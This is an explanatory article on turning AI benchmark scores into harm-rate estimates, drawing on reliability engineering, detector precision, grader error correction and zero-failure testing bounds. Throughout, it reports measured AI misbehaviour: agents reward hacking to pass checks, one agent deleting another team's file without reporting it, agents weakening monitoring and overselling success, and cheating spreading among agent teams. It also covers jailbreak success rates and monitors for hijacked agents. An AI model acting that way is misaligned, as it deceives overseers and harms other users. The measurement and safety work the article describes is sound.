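# From AI benchmark scores to real-world harm rates

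## What benchmark scores report and what a risk assessment needs

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items. Testers run an AI system on them and count its successes or failures. A risk assessment estimates how often a system will cause harm once people use it, and how serious that harm will be. Assessors often treat benchmark scores as evidence for these estimates, so they have to convert a percentage of test items into a number of harmful events per use, per hour or per year. Many of the methods for this come from reliability engineering, whose specialists have worked for decades on the software in aircraft, trains and nuclear plants.

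The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a score of 0.8% for reward hacking in December 2026. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, and it was the lowest among 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and that the testers ran each variant five times. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

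GPT-6.2 Astra's mean cheating rate over 25 scenarios was 0.8%, but that score alone gives little reason to expect it to cheat on eight of every thousand jobs a company gives it. The mean gives each scenario the same weight, so a model that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also score 0.8%. A company whose work resembled that one scenario would then see about 200 cheats in a thousand jobs, while a company with other kinds of work might see none.

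### The usual scores

Accuracy is the share of test items that a system gets right. A model that answers 920 of 1,000 questions correctly has an accuracy of 92%, no matter how much harm the 80 errors would cause in practice.

Testers often grade detectors, such as filters that flag dangerous requests, by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC measures only how well the detector ranks cases. How many dangerous requests get through depends on the threshold the operator picks, and the mix of true and false alarms depends on both that threshold and the base rate, the share of real cases that are positive.

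Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempted attacks in a test that made the model produce the forbidden output. It depends on what the testers count as an attempt. In its November 2026 competition for attackers, Gray Swan counted every user message as one attempt and recorded 157,308 successful attacks in 5.7 million attempts (2.8%). Of the 4,508 participants, 1,179 (26%) succeeded at least once. An assessor concerned about persistent attackers would want a figure closer to the 26%.

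### Reliability measures

In reliability engineering, a demand is an occasion on which a system has to act, such as a user request or an emergency that a protection system must respond to. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the chance that the system fails on a demand drawn at random from real use. A failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, such as an hour of operation or a mile of driving. A harm rate is the expected number of harmful outcomes per demand or per unit of time, and it depends on both the failure and what happens afterward.

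The phrase "from real use" brings in the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs that a system meets in service. Write p(x) for the probability of input x under that profile and f(x) for the chance that the system fails on x. Then

pfd = Σ p(x) · f(x), summed over all inputs x.

A benchmark score has the same form, with the test designers' weights in place of p(x). In Gray Swan's case, each scenario has a weight of 1/25. In general, the two sums are equal only if the weights match real use or the system fails equally often on everything.

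Software engineers have also faced this problem. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out that people speak loosely of a program's reliability when they mean its reliability in a particular environment. The same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another.

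Coding agents show a similar spread. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used the same automated graders, which decide whether an output counts as a failure, on about 8,600 real coding sessions from two sources. In SWE-chat, a public dataset, agents severely weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of sessions and severely oversold their success in 1.8%. In the internal traffic of Transluce, which ran the study, the figures were 0.0% and 0.1%. Different models handled different sessions, so the gap may come partly from the models and partly from the users. An assessor who applied the SWE-chat rates to Transluce's engineers would have overestimated both failures by a factor of ten or more.

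Benchmarks for the same behaviour can also give conflicting results. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both score 4.1% on Gray Swan's test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post, reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in roughly 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in roughly 30% on an unfinished benchmark from Goodhart Labs. Its author calls the work very tentative. In one test environment there, adding one line telling Fable 5.2 that the environment belonged to a benchmark cut its cheating from 34% to 7%. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder variants. Grading also introduces errors. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats its automated monitor's counts of cheating as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases.

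### Chance in the world and uncertainty about it

An assessor might write, "We are 95% confident that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 1 in 1,000." Readers will misread most reliability reports if they confuse the 1 in 1,000, which is a claim about the system and its use, with the 95%, which describes the evidence for that claim.

A conventional program always gives the same output for the same input, but it still has a failure probability because nobody can tell which input will come next. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* explains this with an urn of balls. Each ball stands for one occasion of use and carries a number for the input that arrived on that occasion. The ball is white if the program handles that input correctly and black if it fails, and its color never changes. Inputs that users send often appear on many balls, so the contents of the urn reflect the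 operational profile. Each use of the program corresponds to a random draw, so the pfd is the share of black balls. Language models usually add another element of chance because they sample their words at random, so they may fail today on an input they handled yesterday. The urn can accommodate this if each input has a spread of possible outcomes, but the number of outcomes to track grows quickly.

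Now suppose an assessor draws 100 balls, returning each to the urn, and all are white. Most of the balls in the urn are probably white, but the share of black balls could be 1% or 0.001%. Further draws would reduce the assessor's uncertainty without changing that share.

The upper confidence bound is the highest failure rate compatible with the test results at the stated confidence level. In classical statistics, that level describes the method of calculation. If testers repeated the whole exercise many times, a 95% method would give a bound at or above the true failure rate in at least 95% of the repetitions. For Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1%, Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, so the top is more than six times the bottom. Such an interval accounts for luck in a limited test, but not for differences between the 25 scenarios and a particular customer's work.

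Some engineers reject the whole approach. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that software does not wear out at random as metal does, and that its chance of success is rarely the same each time it runs. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020, then fail the next day.

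The example shows that testers can leave out something important. It is a weaker objection to the idea of a failure probability, because those four years amount to draws from an urn without the one ball that matters. Memory is a harder problem for AI. The simple urn model needs every run to start from the same state, and runs by teams of AI agents that read each other's messages do not. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the team's shared record was still empty. Among agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, the rate was 44% for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% for the rest. A single pfd for such agents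 means little unless the assessor specifies what they have already seen.

### From demands to hours

A pfd becomes a failure rate once the assessor knows how often demands arrive:

failures per hour = demands per hour × pfd.

Suppose 0.8% really were a probability of failure on demand (pfd). A coding service that handled 500 jobs an hour would fail four times an hour. An emergency system with the same pfd, needed once every ten years, would fail about once in 1,250 years.

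The right measure depends on what the system does. Littlewood and Strigini recommend the probability of failure on demand (pfd) for a system that acts only when something else has gone wrong, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor, and a failure rate for one that actively controls a dangerous process. Where a task has a natural length, the chance of completing it without failure may be a better measure. Flight-control systems are most likely to have a safety-related failure at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight can make more sense than a rate per hour.

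IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic and programmable systems, builds this choice into its rules. In low-demand mode, demands come no more than once a year and no more than twice as often as the proof tests, according to the definition in Omron's *What Is The Difference Between Low Demand Mode Of Operation And High*. Proof tests are periodic checks for hidden faults. Here the standard uses the average pfd. For more frequent demands, and for continuous mode, it uses the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. In continuous mode, as Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, describe it, demands are always present as part of normal operation. The standard then has four safety integrity levels (SILs), with level 4 the most demanding. Daniels and Tudor reproduce the bands:

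| Level | Low-demand mode: pfd | High-demand or continuous mode: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

The two columns differ by a factor of 10,000, which is close to the 8,760 hours in a year, so a system that faces one demand a year lands in about the same band by either measure. A pfd of 0.8% would fall in the SIL 2 band. But a coding agent with 500 jobs an hour is far outside low-demand mode, and its four failures an hour would be 400,000 times even the SIL 1 limit for continuous mode if every failure were dangerous. Most are surely not, so the failure rate alone does not give the rate of harm.

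### From failures to harms

Four factors cover that distance:

expected harms = demands × share of demands that are hazardous × chance of failure on a hazardous demand × chance that a failure causes harm.

A hazardous demand is one where a failure could harm someone, such as a question about a drug dose or an instruction to delete files from a shared server. In an invented example, a service receives 1 billion demands a day, of which 1 in 100,000, or 10,000, are hazardous. The system fails on 0.8% of these, or 80 a day. If 1% of those failures cause harm, the expected number of harms is 0.8 a day, or about 290 a year.

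The factors can be multiplied even if they are not independent, as long as each is measured under the right conditions. The failure chance must be the chance of failure on hazardous demands, and the harm chance must be the chance that such a failure causes harm. A benchmark can supply only the failure chance, and only if its items resemble the hazardous demands. Gray Swan describes its reward-hacking test as a test of cheating on ordinary tasks, so the 0.8% result does not show how often a model would cheat on hazardous ones. A model might be more careful when the stakes are visibly high, or less careful because such tasks tend to be harder.

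The number of demands should be in the operator's logs. The hazardous share is much harder to find, because somebody has to examine real traffic and decide which demands are hazardous. If the share in the invented example were 1 in 10,000, the expected harms would rise to 8 a day, and at 1 in 1,000,000 they would fall to 0.08. The result varies by a factor of 100 across this plausible range, whereas halving the model's failure rate would change it by a factor of two.

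There is also little data on how often failures do damage. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving AI agents. An AI classifier rated 40.7% of them negligible, 17.1% significant (a real cost to recover), and 3.4% severe (irreversible or critical harm). An assessor who counted only severe cases as harm would use 3.4% in the chain, while one who also counted significant cases would use 20.5%, so the definition of harm can change the result sixfold. Neither figure is a reliable estimate, because people choose which incidents to post and nobody verified the reports.

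### Where numerical requirements come from

An expected number of harms is useful to a decision-maker who has some idea of how many are tolerable. Littlewood and Strigini describe an orthodox procedure in which engineers set a safety goal for the larger system, such as an industrial plant, model how each kind of computer failure could lead to an accident, and then derive what the computer must achieve. The goal can be modest where the computer replaces something worse. Littlewood and Strigini thought a moderately dependable surgical robot might reduce risk, because the human activity it would replace fails fairly often.

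Civil aviation has the best-known figure, fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation. The International Federation of Airworthiness traces it to an estimate that aircraft systems, if they accounted for 10% of accidents, caused about four accidents per 10 million hours. The objective for all systems together became less than one per 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Dividing that by the assumed 100 or so potentially fatal failure conditions on a large aircraft gives 10⁻⁹ for each. European guidance also describes the standard in words, which the training company Sassofia (2024) restates as failures so unlikely that nobody expects one in the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of one type.

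Even at 10⁻⁹ per hour, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years at about 0.1. At that rate, a probability of 0.1 corresponds to 100 million flight hours, or about 3,300 hours per aircraft per year. They also note that the requirement excludes software faults. Daniels and Tudor point out that DO-178C, the aviation software standard, warns against using its software levels as if they implied failure rates. So aviation is not a precedent for proving by testing that complex software meets a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

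The fleet calculation also shows how much exposure matters. The invented AI service causes 0.8 harms per billion demands, or 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per demand, which is numerically close to the aviation figure. But the service handles 100 million demands in under two and a half hours, while the fleet takes 30 years to fly 100 million hours.

Working backwards through the same chain gives the highest chance of failure the model can have. Suppose the service's operator will accept one harm in 100 days, or 0.01 a day. If there are 10,000 hazardous demands a day and 1% of failures lead to harm, the chance of failure on a hazardous demand can be at most 0.01 / (10,000 × 0.01), or 1 in 10,000. That is 80 times lower than 0.8%, and supporting it at 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 30,000 representative hazardous demands without a failure.

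## From accuracy and AUROC to missed cases and false alarms

Following the chain from demands to harms requires telling hazardous demands from harmless ones, and failed responses from good ones. Nobody can sort millions of conversations a day by hand, so operators rely on automated detectors and testers on automated graders. Both miss some real cases and flag some harmless ones. Accuracy hides these errors when real cases are rare. If 1 conversation in 100,000 is harmful, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.999% accurate.

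### Equal AUROC, different misses

AUROC compares one positive case with one negative case at a time, so it is the same whether positives make up half of real traffic or a millionth of it. It also doesn't use a threshold, so a pair can count as correctly ranked even when both scores are too low for the operator to raise an alarm.

Two invented detectors both have an AUROC of 0.90. Detector A scores 80% of harmful conversations above every harmless one and ranks the other 20% at random among the harmless ones, which gives 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. Detector B scores every harmful conversation above 90% of the harmless ones but below the remaining 10%, which also gives 0.90.

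| Detector | AUROC | Missed at 1% false alarms | Missed at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 19.8% | 18% |
| B | 0.90 | 100% | 0% |

Detector B catches no harmful conversations when the limit is 1%, because the harmless conversations at the top of its ranking use up all the permitted alarms. It is the better of the two detectors when the limit is 10%.

Real detectors show similar gaps. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors that read a language model's internal activations. One had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of positive cases at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. Another, which predicted whether an agent would carry out instructions that an attacker had planted in a tool's output, had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of 38 positive cases at its 5% threshold. Gao considers that test too small because it fell short of the 40-case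 minimum set in advance. Still, if the cases were independent, a monitor that catches 10% of such cases on average would have less than a 2% chance of missing all 38.

The false alarm rate at a chosen threshold is also uncertain. In the same experiment, thresholds that Gao set for 10% false alarms produced 19% to 20% on the test cases. To limit the false alarm rate with a chosen level of confidence, an operator can set the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless cases. The probability that more than a share α of future harmless cases will score higher is then at most (1 − α)^m. For 95% confidence, a 5% limit requires 59 harmless cases, a 1% limit requires 299, and a limit of 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000. This works only if future harmless cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and it doesn't guarantee how many harmful cases the detector will catch.

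### A monitor on 10 million conversations

Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. Its monitor detects 90% of the harmful conversations and raises false alarms on 1% of the rest.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99,999 | 9,899,901 | 9,999,900 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct:

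precision = base rate × detection rate / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate).

Here it is 90 / 100,089, or about 1 alarm in 1,100. An alarm is strong evidence of harm, because it is 90 times as likely for a harmful conversation as for a harmless one (a likelihood ratio of 90). But the odds of harm before an alarm are only 1 in 100,000, and multiplying them by 90 still leaves them below 1 in 1,000.

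The ten missed conversations continue whatever the operator does about alarms. If the service blocks every flagged conversation, it stops the other 90 but also cuts off about 100,000 harmless ones. Having people review every alarm first, at two minutes each, would take more than 3,300 hours a day, or about 420 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. A team that can read only 1,000 randomly chosen alarms a day will find 0.9 harmful conversations on average, so the safeguard as a whole stops about 1% of harmful conversations rather than 90%. Reading the highest-scoring alarms first should help, but AUROC does not show by how much. A review after the conversation has ended may also be too late.

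For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 9 in a million. Some production systems are well below 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's newer filter for dangerous requests flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier one. On 10 million conversations a day, that would be 5,000 flags instead of 38,000. If 100 of those conversations were harmful, at least 98% of the 5,000 flags would still be false.

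Part of the improvement comes from using two stages. A classifier that uses little compute screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one, which in one version received about 10% of traffic. The first stage can raise many false alarms because the second removes most of them. But a harmful exchange has to trigger both stages to be caught, so two stages that each catch 95% would together catch about 90% if their misses were independent.

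Test sets usually contain a far higher share of positives than real traffic does. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked agents and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. One of their own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, but when 2% of sessions contained attacks, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for each true one. The same detection and false-alarm rates would give a precision of about 80% on a test set that was half attacks. Precision at 2% also varied from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on what share of the harmless sessions looked like attacks.

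Base rates also affect how much harm a model's failures can do. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) found in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that 79% of 210 safety benchmarks relied mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates. They propose multiplying the rate at which a model fails to refuse each type of harmful request by that type's share of real queries. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse 2.2% of self-harm requests and 4.9% of hateful or toxic ones. Weighting by prevalence gave estimates of about 1 and 7 failures per 100,000 queries, which widened the gap between the two categories from about twofold to about sixfold.

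Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That is about 63,000 a day, which suggests that each case can get little human attention. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, equal to 11% of appeals but only 0.4% of bans. Neither percentage is a false-alarm rate, because the people who appeal are not a random sample of those banned.

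Human reviewers apply their own thresholds. In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI detected a ChatGPT account that violated the company's policies. OpenAI vice president Ann O'Leary (2026) wrote to Canada's AI minister that reviewers banned the account but did not tell the police, because they saw no credible and imminent planning. Eight months later, DW reports, the user killed eight people in an attack that included a school shooting. A detector's test results would count that account as a correct detection. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account to the police under its revised criteria. Looser criteria catch more such cases, but they also lead OpenAI to report more people who were planning nothing.

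### From frames to hours

A detection rate is measured per unit, such as a message, a conversation or a camera frame, but harm often accumulates over a different unit. If each of n opportunities has a chance p of error and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Without assuming independence, Gao notes, that chance can lie anywhere between p and the smaller of 1 and np. If the monitor in the example had a 1% false-alarm rate per message instead of per conversation, and the errors were independent, it would flag 9.6% of harmless ten-message conversations, producing almost a million alarms a day.

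The same problem arises in vehicle perception systems, with much larger numbers. A camera that takes 30 frames a second takes 108,000 an hour, so 99.9% accuracy per frame means an average of 108 errors an hour. That average could come from 108 scattered errors in every hour, or from 999 perfect hours followed by one in which every frame is wrong.

Many systems can tolerate scattered errors. In a driving case study in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025), the tracking software lost an object only after nine consecutive missed frames, and it took five more to cause a crash. If the same limit of 14 applies to the invented camera, with an object always in view, independent misses would produce a run that long about once in 10³⁷ hours. But misses can cluster, because glare or fog lasts for many frames. If each miss has a 90% chance of being followed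 by another, and overall accuracy stays at 99.9%, the 108 misses an hour come in about 11 runs. A quarter of these last at least 14 frames, which makes 2.7 dangerous gaps an hour.

Simulations support the emphasis on runs of missed frames. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), detecting an object in more than about 75% of frames did not reduce collisions further, while the length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect. *The missing link* (2021), a safety case for automated driving, therefore includes a formula that links errors in single frames to hazardous sequences and varies with conditions.

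To get from perception errors to crashes, *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) multiplies the rate of perception errors by the probability that the car is in a situation where such an error causes a collision. It does this separately for missed objects and false alarms. On German highways, false alarms had to last more than a second, or more than 30 consecutive frames at 30 frames a second, and make the car brake hard throughout before they had noticeable consequences. The model treats errors and dangerous situations as independent, but heavy rain could make both more likely by hiding the car ahead and lengthening the braking distance. The estimated collision rate would then be too low.

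Even with perfect perception, most of the accident risk may remain. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), most of the modelled accidents under the chosen parameters happened because the driving policy, which decides what the car does, failed after the car had detected the hazard correctly. So 108 errors an hour may greatly overstate the danger, and a good score per frame may greatly understate it. Working backwards from a crash rate to a required accuracy is just as unreliable without a model of how errors cluster, which errors the vehicle can tolerate and what else can fail.

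### When the grader is wrong

A failure rate from an automated grader contains the grader's mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes. The rate it reports is

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

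true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a grader with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 1.1% of outputs. The true failure rate is (0.011 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.001 / 0.89, or about 0.11%, which is a tenth of the flagged rate. Of 10,000 outputs, the grader flags 110, but about 100 of those are acceptable outputs flagged by mistake. The other ten or so are real failures, and since the grader catches 90% of failures, there must be about 11 in all.

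This estimate depends almost entirely on the grader's specificity. The corrected rate would be zero if specificity were 98.9% and 1.1% if it were 99.9%. Testers have to estimate specificity from outputs that people have also labelled. If the grader wrongly flags 10 of 1,000 acceptable outputs, the 95% confidence interval for its specificity runs from about 98.2% to 99.5%. The true failure rate could then be anything from zero to about 0.7%, even if the observed rate and the sensitivity were known exactly.

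Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the variance of the corrected rate that shows why. With "failure" as the positive class, it is

variance = [o(1 − o)/n + (1 − t)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + t² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²,

where o is the observed rate, t the true rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. The grader scores n test outputs, and people have labelled m₀ acceptable outputs and m₁ failures. At a true rate of 0.11%, the formula multiplies the uncertainty about specificity by almost 1 and the uncertainty about sensitivity by about a millionth. With 1,000 labelled acceptable outputs, the specificity term alone gives a standard error of 0.35 percentage points, three times the estimate. Cutting that to 0.03 points would take about 140,000 labels. It is much cheaper to have people read the 110 flagged outputs and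 throw out the false ones. The misses remain, and finding those still requires a good estimate of sensitivity.

The same problem affects estimates of base rates. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector with 99% specificity would flag about 1% of messages, 100 times the estimated share. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such figures significantly.

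Recent audits have found graders with specificity well below 99%, and their errors vary with what they grade. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compared an older grader, Claude Sonnet 3.5, with human labels on 855 pairs of responses. Each pair had one response written with stored memories and one without. The grader's specificity was 95% without memories (737 of 772) and 83% with them (566 of 678). Memory raised the share of unsafe responses by 20 percentage points in the grader's labels, from 13% to 34%, and by 11 points in the human labels, from 10% to 21%.

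Other graders mostly miss failures. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested seven of them on 35,508 responses to disguised requests. They caught between 0.67% and 13.81% of unsafe responses to requests for acrostics, one of the two disguises that produced the most unsafe responses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader for transaction agents in production that caught about a fifth of defect patterns. It reported no failures on one dataset, which is almost no evidence of the true rate. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models on human rights, one grader missed about 14 violations for each compliant response it wrongly flagged, while another erred in the opposite direction.

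Testers could measure a grader's error rates once and correct every later result if those rates were stable. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when failures are more common in the labelled set than in the test, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that sensitivity and specificity can differ between the models being graded. On a set of biology questions, one grader's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. The correction divides by this quantity, so at 0.09 it magnifies any error in the numerator about elevenfold. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, correcting both models' scores with the grader's error rates for one of them gave a confident result in favour of the wrong model.

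Human labels are also an imperfect reference. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. If experts disagree about one response in four, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has little meaning unless the assessor defines failure narrowly enough for them to agree.

### From detection to outcome in a mammography trial

Even a detector with well-measured error rates may change outcomes less than its score suggests. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that measured both error rates and outcomes for radiologists working with AI, not for AI alone. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which AI determined whether one or two radiologists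 would read it and helped them spot cancers.

Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The base rate is far higher than in the invented chat service. At the reported rates, screening 1,000 women with AI would find about 6 cancers and raise about 15 false alarms, so nearly a third of the alarms would be correct.

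The share of cancers missed fell by about a quarter, from 26.2% to 19.5%. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last screening, fell by only 12%, from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 women. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the difference was not statistically significant, but the result met the trial's main criterion of ruling out an increase of 20% or more. Interval cancers are so rare that the trial compared only about 82 cases with 93.

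Chance may explain some of the gap between a quarter and 12%, but how sensitivity is calculated explains more. If it is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, the published rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. That matches the 29% increase in detection that the trial had reported earlier, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, whose headline gets the interval-cancer result wrong. AI support therefore found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the rise in sensitivity came from the extra cancers found at screening.

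Some of those extra cancers might otherwise have surfaced at the next screening or after the two-year window, and finding them early could save lives. Others might never have caused symptoms, in which case finding them led to treatment without benefit. Both kinds count as successes in the sensitivity figure. Telling them apart would take longer follow-up, and deaths from breast cancer are rarer than interval cancers.

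## How much failure-free testing a low failure rate requires

When failures are much rarer than the interval cancers in the Swedish trial, testers may see none. Seeing no failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate, and that limit depends mostly on the number of tests.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system fails on each demand with probability p, and the demands are independent. It survives one demand with probability 1 − p and n demands with probability (1 − p)^n. A tester who has seen n demands without a failure asks how large p could be before such a run became too unlikely to believe. At confidence level C, "too unlikely" means a probability below 1 − C, so the upper confidence bound is the p that solves

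(1 − p)^n = 1 − C, or equivalently n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3. The bound at 95% confidence is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. At 99% confidence it is about 4.6/n.

| Failure probability to rule out | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence | Time for 95%, at one test a second |
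|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 299 | 459 | 5 minutes |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 | 50 minutes |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 46,050 | 8 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 460,000 | 3.5 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.6 million | 5 weeks |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million | 11 months |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 460 million | 9.5 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 95 years |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more failure-free tests, while showing that the failure probability is a tenth as large takes ten times as many.

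The figure of 4,603 comes up often in reliability engineering. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes its use in testing software that had to shut down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. A modest probability of failure on demand, 10⁻³, was enough because the reactor had other defences, including a simple backup without software. The utility owned a simulator that produced realistic emergencies, and everyone accepted that testers could tell whether the software had handled each one correctly. The plan was to run 5,000 demands without a failure, slightly more than the 4,603 needed for 99% confidence.

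Even software with a true pfd of 10⁻⁴, ten times better than required, would have a 37% chance of failing such a test by failing at least once in 4,603 demands. Littlewood and Wright also warn against treating the pfd as if it were 10⁻³ after a pass, because the remaining 1% of doubt includes every value from 10⁻³ to 1.

### When a failure occurs

With k failures in n tests, the upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of only 1 − C:

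Σ (n choose i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − i) = 1 − C, summed from i = 0 to k.

When the failure rate is small, the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) upper bound at 95% confidence is about 4.7/n after one failure in n tests, 6.3/n after two and 17/n after ten. One failure in 1,000 tests gives an estimate of 0.1% and an upper bound of 0.47%. Statistical software often reports a two-sided interval instead, which splits the 5% error probability equally between the two ends. For the same data, that interval runs from 0.0025% to 0.56%. With no failures, its upper limit is about 3.7/n rather than 3/n.

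The reactor software could have met its target with one failure in 6,636 demands, or nine in 18,779. But a regulator won't license a safety system with a known fault, so the engineers would have had to fix the fault and test again. One proposal was to repeat the original test. Littlewood and Wright object that any system will eventually pass if its owners can keep repeating the test. A system with a probability of failure on demand of exactly 10⁻³ passes the test about one time in 100.

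Their alternative still counts the failure after the software is repaired. It uses a Bayesian calculation that starts with every pfd equally plausible, and it requires 6,635 demands in total if one has failed. The repaired software must therefore handle another 5,635 demands without failing if the failure came on demand 1,000, but only 2,033 if it came on demand 4,602. The rule assumes that the repair introduces no new fault. This is doubtful for a language model, because developers usually repair one by training it further, which can also change its behaviour on other inputs.

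### Littlewood and Strigini's argument

Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem by asking what a clean run allows an observer to predict. They assumed that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate of λ per hour, so the chance of surviving a further t hours is e^(−λt). An observer with no prior knowledge starts with every value of λ equally plausible. After t₀ hours without failure, Bayes' rule gives λ the probability density t₀ · e^(−λt₀), which makes high rates much less plausible than low ones. Averaging the survival chance over that density gives

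P(no failure in the next t hours) = ∫ e^(−λt) · t₀ · e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t + t₀).

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 without failure is 50%, and the chance of another 10,000 is 9%. The median remaining life equals the time already observed, so a median remaining life of 10⁹ hours requires 10⁹ hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years.

Someone who already trusts the system can test for less time, but nearly all of their final confidence then has to come from that earlier trust. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the target is a median life of a million hours, and the test lasts 1,000 hours. An observer might start out giving the system a 46% chance of surviving a million hours, and the test would raise that to the 50% that the target requires. Littlewood and Strigini concede that their starting assumption of complete ignorance is unrealistic,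 but changing it doesn't remove a gap of several orders of magnitude unless the observer has strong scientific grounds for confidence before testing begins.

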